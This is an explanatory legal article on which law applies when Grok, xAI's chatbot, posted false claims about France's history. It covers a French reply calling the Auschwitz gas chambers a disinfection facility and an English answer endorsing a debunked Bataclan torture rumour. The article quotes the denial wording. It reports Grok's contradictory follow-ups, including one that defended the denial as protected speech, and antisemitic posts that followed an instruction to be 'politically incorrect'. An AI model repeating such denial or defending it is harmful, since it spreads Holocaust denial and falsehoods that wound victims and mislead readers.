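# Which law applies when a foreign chatbot makes false claims about a country's history?

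## What did Grok say about Auschwitz and the Bataclan, and why is jurisdiction in question?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an American company that Elon Musk founded. It has its own site and app, and it also answers questions on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Within a few days in November 2025, it made false claims about two events that matter a great deal in France. It wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used for disinfection, and it endorsed an old rumour that the gunmen who attacked the Bataclan concert hall in Paris in 2015 had tortured and mutilated people there.

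Many European states have memory laws, which forbid or penalise certain statements about historical events. In France, it is a crime to deny the Nazi genocide of the Jews. The United States has no such crime, and the First Amendment to its Constitution would be an obstacle to creating one. A text can therefore be lawful in the home country of the company that produced it but criminal where people read it. This raises questions of jurisdiction: which state's law applies, which courts may hear the case, and what those courts can do about a company that stays abroad.

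### The Auschwitz post

On Monday 17 November 2025, Grok claimed in a French reply to a user on X that the installations at Auschwitz were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", with ventilation suited to that purpose "rather than mass executions". It added that the cyanide residues found there were minute and fitted decontamination but not repeated homicidal gassing. *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X*, the statement in which the French rights groups LDH and SOS Racisme announced a criminal complaint three days later, records the French wording.

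The SS used Zyklon B to murder prisoners at Auschwitz-Birkenau, where more than a million people died, most of them Jews. Zyklon B was a pesticide, and the camp also used it against lice, which makes the disinfection claim superficially plausible. The argument from cyanide residues is common in denial literature, and the Associated Press described the disinfection claim as language long associated with Holocaust denial.

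The exact words matter in a criminal case, and second-hand accounts have already changed them. A commentary in Worldcrunch attributes to Grok the claim that the chambers served to "disinfect Jews against typhus", but that phrase does not appear in the passage the rights groups quoted.

By 18:00 GMT on the Wednesday, the post had a million views and was still online, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*, a report by the news agency AFP carried by Justice Info. The Auschwitz Memorial, the museum on the site of the camp, highlighted the exchange on X and objected that it distorted historical fact and broke the platform's rules. Ministers reported the post to the Paris prosecutor, who added it to an existing investigation of X.

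Grok's follow-ups contradicted each other. According to Worldcrunch, when a user challenged the answer, Grok replied that the US Constitution protects freedom of expression and allows critical examination of historical narratives, and that the label "denialism" stifles debate. The same account later posted that the original reply was wrong and had been deleted, and cited the evidence that the gas chambers killed more than a million people. The Associated Press noted that X added no clarification of its own. When the agency's reporters asked Grok about Auschwitz that Friday, the answers appeared historically accurate.

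These retractions deserve less weight than a newspaper's correction. Grok generates an apology the same way it generated the error, usually because a user prompted it, and neither text shows what anyone at the company knew or decided.

### The Bataclan answer

The Bataclan falsehood surfaced around the tenth anniversary of the attacks of 13 November 2015, which killed 130 people in and around Paris, 89 of them at the concert hall. A post on X alleged that the attackers had castrated, raped and disembowelled victims before killing them, and that the French authorities had hidden this for the sake of "social cohesion". Isegoria's *The Bataclan attack started with 1,200 rounds of AK fire* (2025), an entry on a personal blog, quotes Grok's answer about the claim. The answer, in English, opened with "Yes", affirmed "elements of torture and mutilation", and cited multiple eyewitnesses, survivors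 and official French parliamentary inquiries. It treated only the rapes as contested.

The National Assembly did set up a commission of inquiry into the state's means of fighting terrorism, chaired by Georges Fenech with Sébastien Pietrasanta as rapporteur. Its *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Assemblée nationale, 2016) is dated 5 July 2016. The rumour entered the public record at one of the commission's hearings, and the Paris prosecutor rejected it at another. Snopes, an American fact-checking site, published translated extracts from both.

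On 21 March 2016 a police officer told the commission that, after the assault, a colleague he did not know had been in tears, gone off to vomit and described what he had seen inside. The officer had gone in on the ground floor, where he saw only people hit by bullets. Later that month the commission questioned François Molins, then the Paris prosecutor. "It's a rumor," Molins answered. He said the forensic doctors were categorical that there had been no act of barbarism and no use of knives. One witness had spoken of a castration, but he said no finding corroborated it. Snopes treats both sessions as debunking the story, which slightly overstates the officer's testimony, since he was passing on a second-hand account and the medical evidence came from Molins.

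The story began to spread widely in English in July 2016. The day after the truck attack in Nice, a website called Heat Street claimed that the testimony had been suppressed, and larger outlets followed. Washington Free Beacon's *France Suppressed Police Testimony About Torture in Bataclan Concert Hall* reported the beheadings and disembowelments as police findings and added that survivors had described the attackers filming them. In fact, the French authorities had published the hearings. Hundreds of people left the hall physically unharmed, and Snopes noted that none had come forward with such an account. Nothing in that record matches the survivors and multiple eyewitnesses in Grok's answer, and the prosecutor had dismissed the story at the inquiry that Grok cited as proof.

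### How a language model arrives at a false past

Grok is built on a large language model, a system that learns from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow others. Developers then train such a model further towards the answers they prefer, give it standing instructions, and often connect it to a web search. The model draws on all of this to compose each reply piece by piece, and nothing guarantees that the result is checked against an established record. Some errors are "hallucinations", or details the model made up. Others come from falsehoods in the text it learned from or retrieved for the reply.

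The Bataclan answer looks like a mixture of the two. There are many sensational English articles about the torture story, while the testimony that undercuts it is in French minutes that few people outside France have read. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and monitors online falsehoods, explained in Lawfare that a handful of unreliable sources can shape a model's reply where mainstream coverage is thin or fragmented between languages. The effect also appears in the chatbot of the French company Mistral. Euronews (2025) cites a French newspaper's finding that the chatbot repeated falsehoods about France and the presidential couple in 58 per cent of its English answers but only 31 per cent of its French ones.

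Few events are better documented than the killings at Auschwitz, so a lack of sources cannot explain Grok's post about them. xAI's instructions to Grok are a more plausible cause, though nobody has publicly shown what caused the post. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI told Grok in its published instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then produced antisemitic posts that invoked Hitler. Musk blamed the model for being "too eager to please and easy to manipulate", while others blamed the hateful online material it had learned from. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found both explanations too simple in *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025). The cause matters legally because a company writes its instructions and can change them quickly, whereas a bias absorbed from billions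 of web pages is harder to trace to anyone's decision.

It also matters where the reply appears. A stand-alone chatbot answers a question about Auschwitz privately and generates a new answer for the next person who asks. On X, as DW's *Fact check* (2025) describes, users tag Grok under other people's posts and ask whether a claim is true. Grok replies from its own account, and the reply stays up, where others can view and share it like any other post. The practice is widespread. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts on that conflict alone and found inaccurate and contradictory verifications among them. The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Grok misidentified the man who had disarmed one of the Bondi Beach attackers and falsely alleged that a victim had staged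 his injuries.

### How common such errors are

Tests from 2026 suggest that chatbots reject most false stories but still repeat enough of them to matter. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question (did this happen?) and a leading one (why did this happen?) about each narrative, and in July put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, with web access. About three-quarters of the 180 answers debunked the narrative. The rest were not all simply false, since they include answers that NPR classed as "muddled" as well as complete failures.

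The chatbots also did better than ordinary search engines, whose first page of results more often left the falsehood unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. In one failure, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed on illegally. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, but the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never published it. Meta AI's answer included a caution in the sixth paragraph. Google disputed the method, arguing that such questions are rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context.

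From February 2026, reporters at the charity Full Fact put a neutrally worded question to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok just before publishing each fact check, and asked again afterwards. In five months they logged 39 major errors, most of them about images and video. For example, models called fabricated photographs genuine and mistook a fire in Glasgow for a missile strike on Tel Aviv. Grok appears in 26 of the 39 entries on Full Fact's list. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate. In several cases the models corrected themselves once the fact check was online, sometimes citing it. In others they repeated the error, and Grok once corrected an error but made a new one. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access, which differs from what ordinary users see.

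Results shift with the questions and the scoring:

- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put ten false claims to 11 chatbots in January and found that they repeated them more than 28 per cent of the time.
- Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 24 per cent of the time and seven Chinese ones 53 per cent, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.
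- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study with more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, in which nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error.
- Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions, mostly on British civic matters, that the charity asked daily for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive questions.

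These tests all covered current news or public affairs. None measured how often a chatbot denies a thoroughly documented crime of the 1940s, and that rate is probably far lower. But a low rate is only partly reassuring on a public platform, where a single bad reply reached a million views.

### The companies and the countries

Several companies are involved in a single Grok reply. xAI built the model, and X Corp., also American, runs the social network. Musk merged the two businesses in March 2025, so a single group both made the chatbot and hosted its output when the Auschwitz post appeared. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over that group in early 2026, which is why NPR lists Grok's maker as SpaceXAI. X users in the European Union have their contract with an Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company in Dublin, rather than with either American firm. X also has offices in Paris, which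 French investigators have searched.

The Auschwitz post has a maker and an owner in the United States, a service provider in Ireland, readers and complainants in France, and a subject in what is now Poland. The Bataclan answer has a French subject and French victims, but its link to France is weaker, at least in terms of audience, because it was in English and its natural audience was people anywhere who read the rumour in English.

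### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers, and a state may hold one without the others.

Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make its law apply to conduct. Holocaust denial is an offence in France, but it is unsettled whether that offence covers a text that an American company's software generated and people in France read. France can point to the post's language and readers, while the company can point to the country where it designed the system. The fact that a statement concerns a country's history does little to support either side. International law allows jurisdiction based on links such as territory, the nationality of the offender or victim, and the protection of a state's vital interests, but it gives a country no general right to regulate what foreigners abroad write about its past.

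Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to try a case. In criminal matters it usually goes together with the power to prescribe, because criminal courts apply their own state's law. If the French offence covers the Auschwitz post, a French court can normally try it. In civil cases the two powers don't always go together. If a Bataclan survivor sued over the mutilation story, a Paris court might accept the case and then find that another country's law governs all or part of it. It might also decide that the defendant's connection with France is too slight for it to hear the claim.

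Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to carry out the result, and it is the most strictly territorial of the three. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to extend their laws and the reach of their courts to events abroad, but may not exercise their power on another state's territory without permission. French police can therefore search an office in Paris, as they did in the investigation of X that DW describes, but they cannot search one in Texas, and prosecutors cannot fetch a witness from there. *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026) reports that prosecutors invited Musk to a voluntary interview on 20 April 2026 and he did not come. They could only note that day that those they had summoned were absent.

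## When does French law punish the denial of a historical crime?

French law punishes the public denial of a limited set of crimes, each tied in some way to a court's findings. It does not punish most other false statements about the past. The denial offence is in Article 24 bis of the statute of 29 July 1881 on the freedom of the press (the 1881 Press Law), which defines most French speech offences. It covers what Grok wrote about Auschwitz, but not its equally false claims about the Bataclan.

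### The crimes on the list

Parliament created the offence on 13 July 1990 with the Gayssot Act, named after the Communist deputy Jean-Claude Gayssot. Holocaust denial had gained ground in France during the 1980s. The Sénat's *Projet de loi de cohésion républicaine par la lutte contre le racisme* (2026), a government bill published with its impact study, explains that deniers wrote cautiously and in the style of historical research, so their texts often escaped the rules on incitement and racial defamation. Parliament therefore decided to punish the denial itself, which it regarded as a way to disguise antisemitism.

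The first paragraph of the article still punishes anyone who publicly "contests" the existence of crimes against humanity as the Nuremberg Charter of 8 August 1945 defined them: murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation and other inhumane acts against civilians, and persecution on political, racial or religious grounds. The crimes must also have been committed either by members of an organisation that the Nuremberg tribunal declared criminal (the leadership corps of the Nazi party, the SS, its intelligence service the SD, and the Gestapo) or by someone whom a French or international court has found guilty of such crimes.

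Until 2017 the article covered only crimes under the Nuremberg definition, as a justice minister said in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale about the Armenian genocide. A law of 27 January 2017 added a second paragraph for other genocides, other crimes against humanity, enslavement and war crimes, with definitions from the French criminal code and the Statute of the International Criminal Court. The second paragraph applies only where a French or international court has convicted someone of the crime. Neither paragraph mentions terrorism.

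### What a prosecutor has to prove

The statement must be public. Article 23 of the 1881 Press Law lists the means of publication, from speeches and posters to any electronic communication to the public, and courts consider how many people could read the words and what connected those readers. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la lutte contre le racisme* (2026), an opinion from the body that advises the government on bills, cites a ruling that remarks on a social-media account were not public because only a handful of approved contacts could see them. It cites another that protects a personal letter unless the sender gave up all confidentiality. By the same reasoning, an answer that one user reads in a private chatbot session would probably fall outside the offence, at least until somebody publishes it.

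The second paragraph punishes those who have "denied, minimised or trivialised in an outrageous manner" the crimes it covers, while the first uses only the word "contested". The difference is small in practice, because the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, reads "contested" broadly. One of its leading cases concerned the politician Éric Zemmour, who claimed on television in 2019 that Marshal Pétain, the head of the Vichy regime, saved the French Jews. The civil parties argued before the Cour de cassation (2023) that denial is punishable even when disguised as doubt or insinuation, and that the SS need not have carried out every part of the crime. The court overturned Zemmour's acquittal, and a Paris appeal court convicted him in April 2025.

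French courts also punish denial presented as an argument about technical details. On 22 September 2026 a Paris court sentenced Vincent Reynouard to eight months in prison for articles in the far-right magazine *Rivarol*. He had argued that "large gas chambers for a thousand people" were technically impossible (Cregor, 2026, *French Holocaust denier jailed for saying gas chambers were 'made-up stories'*). The court said the size and capacity of the chambers were irrelevant, because someone who denies that they existed is questioning one of the principal methods of the extermination, and so denies the extermination.

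The statute gives less guidance on intent than on any other element of the offence. According to the impact study, courts infer intent from the words themselves, by considering whether the author kept any distance from the claim, wrote objectively and with caution, or had plainly taken sides. The prosecution can therefore prove intent without a diary entry or private confession. But this method assumes a human author, and whose intent counts when a machine composed the words is a separate question about responsibility.

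The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a fine of €45,000. Since 2021 it has been three years and €75,000 for public officials who commit the offence in the course of their duties. A court can also order the offender to display or circulate the judgment.

Prosecutors have one year to act, compared with three months for most press offences. For the Auschwitz post of 17 November 2025, the year ended on 17 November 2026, unless an investigative or procedural step had restarted it. A prosecutor's written request for an investigation restarts the year if it sets out the statements and names the offence, but a complaint alone does not.

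The government's bill may soon change this wording. It would replace "contested" in the first paragraph with the longer formula from the second, and would add that it makes no difference if third parties, such as the French police who rounded up Jews for deportation, carried out some or all of the crime. The Conseil d'État considers that this change would write settled case law into the statute. The bill would also let courts bar offenders from elected office. Public Sénat's *Le projet de loi de lutte contre le racisme et l'antisémitisme sera* (2026) reports that the Sénat, the upper house, is to debate the bill on 14 December 2026. The present text will still apply to Grok's post because, under French criminal law, new offences and harsher penalties do not apply to earlier acts.

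### Why some atrocities are missing

Whether French law punishes the denial of a historical crime depends on court judgments, not on the scale of the crime or the strength of the historical evidence. This is because of three decisions by the Conseil constitutionnel, the body that reviews whether French statutes comply with the constitution.

France recognised the Armenian genocide by statute in 2001. In January 2012, Parliament voted to punish anyone who contested or outrageously minimised a genocide "recognised as such by French law", although a Sénat committee had proposed rejecting the bill as inadmissible. The Conseil constitutionnel (2012) struck it down on 28 February, holding that Parliament had unconstitutionally interfered with freedom of expression by making it an offence to dispute crimes that Parliament itself had recognised and labelled.

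Four years later the Gayssot Act itself came under review. The challenger was Reynouard, who appears only as "Vincent R." in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2015-512 QPC* (2016). He argued that the article restricted free expression and discriminated between victims, since it protected the memory of some crimes against humanity and ignored others. On 8 January 2016 the Conseil constitutionnel (2016) rejected both arguments. It held that the article prohibited only explicit or implicit denial and outrageous minimisation, so historical debate remained free. On equality, it held that a crime established by a French or international court differed from one recognised by Parliament or by some other court. It added that denial of the Nazi crimes, some of them committed on French soil, was racist and antisemitic in itself.

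In the third decision, of 26 January 2017, the Conseil constitutionnel struck down half of the planned extension. Parliament had wanted the new paragraph to apply where a court had convicted someone of the crime, or where the denial amounted to incitement to hatred or violence, even without a conviction. The second condition would have covered denial of the Armenian genocide and the slave trade. The Conseil found this condition unnecessary, because incitement to racial hatred was already an offence, and harmful, because it would have left people unsure which statements about debated events were lawful.

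The three rulings leave France with this map:

| Event | Conviction by a French or international court? | Does the denial offence apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi genocide of the Jews | Yes, at Nuremberg and in France | Yes, first paragraph |
| Genocide of the Tutsi in Rwanda, 1994 | Yes, by a UN tribunal and in France | Yes, second paragraph |
| Srebrenica massacre, 1995 | Yes, by a UN tribunal | Yes, second paragraph |
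| Armenian genocide, from 1915 | No | No |
| Atlantic slave trade | No | No |
| Paris attacks, November 2015 | Yes, but for terrorist crimes | No |

The result is defensible as constitutional law but odd as a policy of remembrance. Ottoman courts-martial convicted some of the organisers of the Armenian killings in 1919 and 1920, but those convictions do not count because the courts were neither French nor international. If a crime's perpetrators died before anyone set up a suitable tribunal, denying it can never become punishable under this rule, however good the evidence. The advantage is that politicians cannot extend the ban to other crimes by a simple vote, as the 2012 law would have allowed.

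### Rwanda and the reach of the second paragraph

Article 24 bis does not require the crime to have taken place in France or involved French people. The Auschwitz murders happened in occupied Poland, and since 2017 courts have also applied the article to Rwanda, where Hutu extremists killed several hundred thousand Tutsi between April and July 1994.

The most prominent defendant is Charles Onana, a French-Cameroonian writer. His 2019 book about Operation Turquoise, the French military mission to Rwanda in the summer of 1994, put the word genocide in quotation marks and called the idea that a Hutu regime had planned a genocide one of the century's great swindles. In 2020, FIDH, an international federation of human-rights groups, filed a complaint over about twenty passages, together with LDH and Survie, an association that campaigns on French policy in Africa (FIDH, *Opening of the trial of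 Charles Onana in Paris*, 2024).

On 9 December 2024 the Paris criminal court fined Onana €8,400 and his publisher, Damien Serieyx, €5,000. AFP's *Génocide au Rwanda* (2024) adds that the two men also had to pay the associations €11,000 in total. The court found that Onana had minimised, trivialised and contested the genocide in an outrageous manner, and had discredited all the judgments that established it. It convicted him of complicity because the 1881 Press Law treats the publisher as the principal offender and the writer as an accomplice.

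The judgment is not final. The Paris appeal court was due to hear the case on 2 September 2026 but postponed it to 2 and 3 June 2027 because the court had not properly summoned the publisher. Gauthier (2026) describes the hearing in *Génocide au Rwanda*, but is president of an association that joined the case against Onana, so the account comes from one side of the dispute. The defence also wanted to wait for a separate ruling on Operation Turquoise. The prosecution replied that the trial concerned passages about the genocide and its existence, and that the French operation was irrelevant to them.

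The appeal will test the line between denying a genocide and disagreeing about its causes. Onana's defenders can point out that the UN tribunal for Rwanda reached different verdicts on planning. Jean Kambanda, the prime minister during the genocide, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit it, while the tribunal acquitted Colonel Théoneste Bagosora of conspiracy but convicted him of genocide. A historian can therefore question how far ahead the killers planned without denying that they committed genocide, though this argument doesn't explain Onana's inverted commas as easily.

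In an earlier case, however, the Paris court acquitted the journalist Natacha Polony in May 2022. She had said on the radio in 2018 that Rwanda had seen bastards facing other bastards, with no good side. Survivors' groups thought this put victims and killers on the same level. The two judgments suggest that a crude or wounding account of a genocide is not enough for a conviction, and that the court looks for a challenge to the existence or scale of the crime.

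### The limits set in Strasbourg

The European Convention on Human Rights also binds France, and the European Court of Human Rights has dealt with denial under Articles 10 and 17. Article 10 protects free expression, including, as the Conseil d'État notes, statements that call historical truths into question. A state may restrict that freedom only where the restriction is necessary in a democratic society. Article 17 denies protection to people who use Convention rights to destroy the rights of others, and the Court has used it to exclude some Holocaust denial from Article 10 altogether.

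*Garaudy v. France* (2003) is the main example. French courts had convicted the philosopher Roger Garaudy over a book that disputed the Nazi genocide and the gas chambers. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed his complaint about the denial conviction without weighing his interests against the state's. It reasoned that denying clearly established facts such as the Holocaust is not historical research, and that the real aim of such work is to rehabilitate Nazism and accuse the victims of falsifying history.

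In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), by contrast, the Court's Grand Chamber held by ten votes to seven that Switzerland had violated the speaker's freedom of expression. Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, had called the Armenian genocide an "international lie" at public events in Switzerland, and Swiss courts had convicted him of racial discrimination. The Grand Chamber found that he had spoken on a matter of public interest and had not called for hatred. It also found that Switzerland had no direct link to the events of 1915 and that nothing indicated his words would cause serious tension there.

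The majority would protect Perinçek and not Garaudy because of the history of particular countries, not because the evidence for one genocide was stronger. It said that in states that lived through the Nazi crimes, Holocaust denial always carries an antisemitic and anti-democratic message, even when presented as impartial research. Courts may therefore, in its view, presume the incitement that they would otherwise have to find in the speaker's words and their context. France, whose wartime authorities helped to deport Jews, is plainly one of those states.

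In *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), the Strasbourg court extended this approach to a politician's speech in a regional parliament. The day after Holocaust Remembrance Day, Udo Pastörs, a member of the far-right NPD, had spoken of the "so-called Holocaust" and its use for political and commercial ends. German courts gave him a suspended sentence. The Strasbourg court examined the case under Article 10, read in the light of Article 17, and rejected the free-speech complaint as manifestly ill-founded. It quoted the German regional court that had heard his appeal, which compared slipping the denial into a longer speech to putting poison in a glass of water in the hope that nobody would notice at once.

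A conviction for denying the Tutsi genocide falls somewhere between these cases. The presumption about Holocaust denial does not obviously extend to Rwanda, so a complaint from Onana would probably need the fuller examination that Perinçek's received. France would have better arguments than Switzerland had, because an international tribunal has ruled on the events and because France supported the Rwandan government at the time and sent troops.

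### Should a state punish denial at all?

Some of the law's best-known critics spent years fighting deniers. The historian Pierre Vidal-Naquet, whose parents died at Auschwitz, published a detailed refutation of the French denier Robert Faurisson and still opposed the Gayssot Act. In December 2005 he was one of 19 historians who demanded the repeal of parts of several French memory laws. They argued that in a free state neither parliament nor the courts should define historical truth. The UN Human Rights Committee has also become more critical of such laws. In 1996 it accepted Faurisson's conviction on the facts but warned that the Gayssot Act's wording might lead to wrongful restrictions in other cases. In 2011 it stated generally that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the UN covenant on civil and political rights.

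The dispute returned with a bill by the deputy Caroline Yadan that dealt with denial as well as new forms of antisemitism. SAF (2026), a French lawyers' union, objected that the bill singled out the Nuremberg crimes even more than existing law did. The union warned that a person who compared them with other atrocities might be charged with trivialising them. The Assemblée nationale (2026) recorded the bill's withdrawal on 16 April, but the objection is also relevant to the government's text, which keeps separate rules for the Nazi crimes.

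Defenders of the law reply that historians remain free to revise death tolls in good faith, argue about when the Nazi leadership decided on extermination, or study how a particular camp worked. French courts have used the article against people who deny the crime or drastically understate it, and since 1990 it has not put mainstream Holocaust research at risk. The defenders also argue that because deniers accuse survivors and Jewish organisations of a vast fraud, their claims are accusations against living people rather than ordinary opinions about history.

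That second reply seems stronger for Holocaust denial than for everything the 2017 extension covers, where it can be harder to tell hostility to a group from a political quarrel about a war. The reply also doesn't settle whether prosecution works. Cregor reports that Reynouard had ten earlier convictions since 2006, and that *Rivarol*'s editor Jérôme Bourbon, whom the court sentenced alongside him, had 22. The law has not deterred these two men. It may deter larger publishers and platforms, which have more to lose, but that effect is much harder to observe.

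### What EU law requires

EU law limits France's freedom to abolish the offence. Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA, which the member states adopted on 28 November 2008 to combat racism through criminal law, requires them to punish people who publicly condone, deny or grossly trivialise genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It covers the crimes in the Nuremberg Charter and the Statute of the International Criminal Court, where the perpetrators targeted a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The maximum sentence must be at least one to three years in prison.

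The obligation is narrower than the French offence because it applies only to statements likely to incite violence or hatred against such a group. States may narrow it further to statements that are likely to disturb public order or are threatening, abusive or insulting. They may also restrict the denial and trivialisation offences to crimes that a court has established in a final decision, which is close to what France did in its second paragraph.

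National laws differ on whether denial alone is a crime. French law presumes that Holocaust denial has a racist effect, so prosecutors don't have to prove it in each case. German law punishes denial of Nazi crimes only if it is capable of disturbing the public peace. Spain's Constitutional Court struck down the offence of mere denial in 2007, and the current Spanish law requires incitement or a climate of hostility. In Italy, denial only increases the penalty for racist propaganda or incitement. The same chatbot reply could therefore meet the definition of a crime in France, while prosecutors in Spain or Italy would have to prove something more.

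### The two Grok answers

The Auschwitz post satisfies the elements of the offence that depend on its text. It was published as a public reply on X. The crime at issue is the extermination of Jews by the SS, an organisation that the Nuremberg tribunal declared criminal. The post contested that crime by attributing another purpose to the gas chambers and offering technical arguments against their repeated use for killing.

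In the Reynouard judgment, the court rejected the distinction a defence lawyer could draw between discussing the engineering of one camp, as the post did, and claiming that the Holocaust did not happen. The precedent is close, since Reynouard also relied on supposed technical impossibilities. The post presented the denial as a finding, without the caution or distance that courts look for when they assess intent. Grok's later correction would not cancel the offence, which is complete on publication, but a judge could consider a prompt retraction when setting a penalty. It is uncertain whether any person or company can be held responsible for the words as their author or publisher.

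The Bataclan answer falls outside Article 24 bis for two independent reasons. First, the article does not cover denial of this kind of crime. In June 2022, a special court in Paris convicted 20 people over the November 2015 attacks, but that judgment concerned terrorist offences, not genocide, crimes against humanity, enslavement or war crimes. Even a flat statement that nobody died at the Bataclan would fall outside the article.

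Grok's false claims about 13 November also fall outside the article because they exaggerated the cruelty of the massacre. Grok said there had been torture and mutilation, which the investigation had ruled out. The article punishes only denial, minimisation and trivialisation, so it would not cover a chatbot that invented an additional atrocity at Auschwitz either. The rights groups LDH and SOS Racisme made the same distinction. They announced a complaint for denial over the Auschwitz reply, and mentioned the claims about 13 November only as false news that Grok had passed on earlier.

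## Do France's false-news laws cover a false account of a past event?

France's false-news laws usually don't cover a false account of a past event. The false-news offence in Article 27 of the 1881 Press Law covers only "news", and French courts don't count information that is already public as news. A law of December 2018 drops that condition but applies only in the months before a national vote. When Grok endorsed the Bataclan rumour in November 2025, the story had been circulating for nine years and the next presidential election was 17 months away.

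### What Article 27 punishes

A prosecutor must prove that the defendant published, spread or reproduced news, that it was false, that the defendant acted in bad faith, and that this disturbed the public peace or was likely to. The article also covers forged documents and documents falsely attributed to someone. The offence carries no prison term, and the maximum fine is €45,000, or €135,000 if the news could damage the morale of the armed forces or hamper a war effort. According to a 2017 bill in the Sénat, Jules Simon called the offence superfluous during the debates on the 1881 law, because the public was growing more intelligent and newspapers were multiplying.

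Falsity is often the easiest element to prove. The Ministère de la Justice's *L’appréhension judiciaire de la lutte contre les manipulations de l’information* (2026), a technical note on the case law, explains that false information may be entirely invented or may add false details to a true account. The Bataclan story is the second kind.

Bad faith means that the author knew the information was inaccurate. A court cannot infer this knowledge from the falsity alone, but it may do so if the claim was implausible to the person spreading it. In a case decided by the Cour de cassation in 1963, the courts convicted a journalist and the publisher over an invented story that bombers had used a French base in Morocco for operations in the Algerian war. The journalist had lived in Morocco and investigated there before inventing the story.

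The threat to public peace must also be serious. In 2000, a court in Nanterre convicted a journalist who had hired extras to stage an attack on police officers. It found that the report had spread fear and tension in a recognisable town and the town hall had to respond urgently to calm people.

The European Court of Human Rights has narrowed the offence further for people who only repeat a falsehood. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), it ruled in favour of a man who had handed out eight copies of a forged newspaper announcing the president's death during an election campaign. He had not written it, and the Court held that free expression extends to passing on information even when its truth is in serious doubt.

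In practice, the public prosecutor decides whether to bring a case, because the offence protects public order rather than a particular victim. The 1881 Press Law lets certain associations take legal action over denial, but not over false news. Prosecutors have three months from publication to bring a case, and they must choose the right offence from the start. According to the Ministère de la Justice, a court that finds the charge wrongly classified cannot substitute Article 27 and must acquit.

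### Does the news have to be new?

The sources disagree slightly on whether false news can concern a past event. According to the ministry's note, the information must relate to a current event or fact, which would exclude history altogether. Other accounts of the case law are broader. *Amendement n° 209* (Moutchou, 2018), which the Assemblée nationale adopted while debating the 2018 law, summarises the courts' definition as a precise and detailed fact, "current or past but not yet disclosed". The 2017 bill in the Sénat attributes a similar definition to the Paris appeal court, which described news as something told to a person who does not yet know it.

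Both definitions exclude information that is already public, so the date of disclosure matters more than the date of the event. If someone forged an order for a wartime massacre and presented it in 2026 as an archival discovery, it could be false news under the broader definition, even though the supposed events took place in the 1940s. Holocaust deniers' false claim that the Auschwitz gas chambers were for disinfection could not count as false news under either definition, because they have been publishing it for decades.

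A prosecutor could reply that an old falsehood is new to anyone reading it for the first time, and the appeal court's wording gives that argument some support. But almost any statement is new to somebody, so the condition would then exclude very little. This reading also conflicts with the ministry's note, which says that repeating disclosed information is not news.

Grok's answer about the Bataclan therefore does not meet the first element, because the torture story had been public since 2016. Grok added that official inquiries supported the story, but the 2016 articles had already presented the police testimony that way.

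Bad faith and the effect on public peace would also be hard to prove. The medical evidence shows that the account is false, but bad faith would require that someone knew of that evidence, and a chatbot's answer does not identify any such person. On public peace, a prosecutor could argue that the allegation that the authorities had hidden atrocities might inflame hostility towards Muslims around the anniversary. That is arguable, but nothing on record resembles the alarm in the Nanterre case. In any event, the three-month limitation period expired in February 2026, unless a prosecutor had taken a formal step that restarted it.

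A new answer would start a new limitation period. The Cour de cassation reaffirmed in 2020 that a site owner who deliberately reactivates a closed website publishes its contents again, which starts a new period. The same reasoning should apply when Grok generates the claim again, though the claim would still not count as news.

### The 2018 election law

Parliament passed the law of 22 December 2018 on the manipulation of information after false stories about Emmanuel Macron circulated during the 2017 presidential campaign. The law created an urgent court order, now in Article L. 163-2 of the electoral code. The order is a civil measure to stop a falsehood from spreading and does not punish the author.

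The prosecutor, a candidate, a party or anyone else with an interest may apply to the Paris court. The judge has 48 hours to rule, and the appeal court has another 48. The judge can order hosting services, including platforms, or, failing them, internet access providers, to take any necessary and proportionate measure. The procedure covers presidential, parliamentary and European elections and referendums, but not local elections.

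The legislators deliberately avoided the word "news" in the 2018 law. *Amendement n° AC153*, by Pau-Langevin, Juanico and colleagues, reports the Conseil d'État's view that "false information" is a wider term because it includes information that has already been disclosed. The law can therefore cover old falsehoods about history.

Other conditions limit that breadth. The statement must be an inaccurate or misleading allegation of fact that is likely to distort the coming vote, and its dissemination must be deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the procedure on 20 December 2018 but added limits. The impact study in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026) sets them out. Judges may act only against statements that they can objectively show to be false, and not against opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies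 or simple exaggerations. Both the falsity and the risk to the vote must be manifest.

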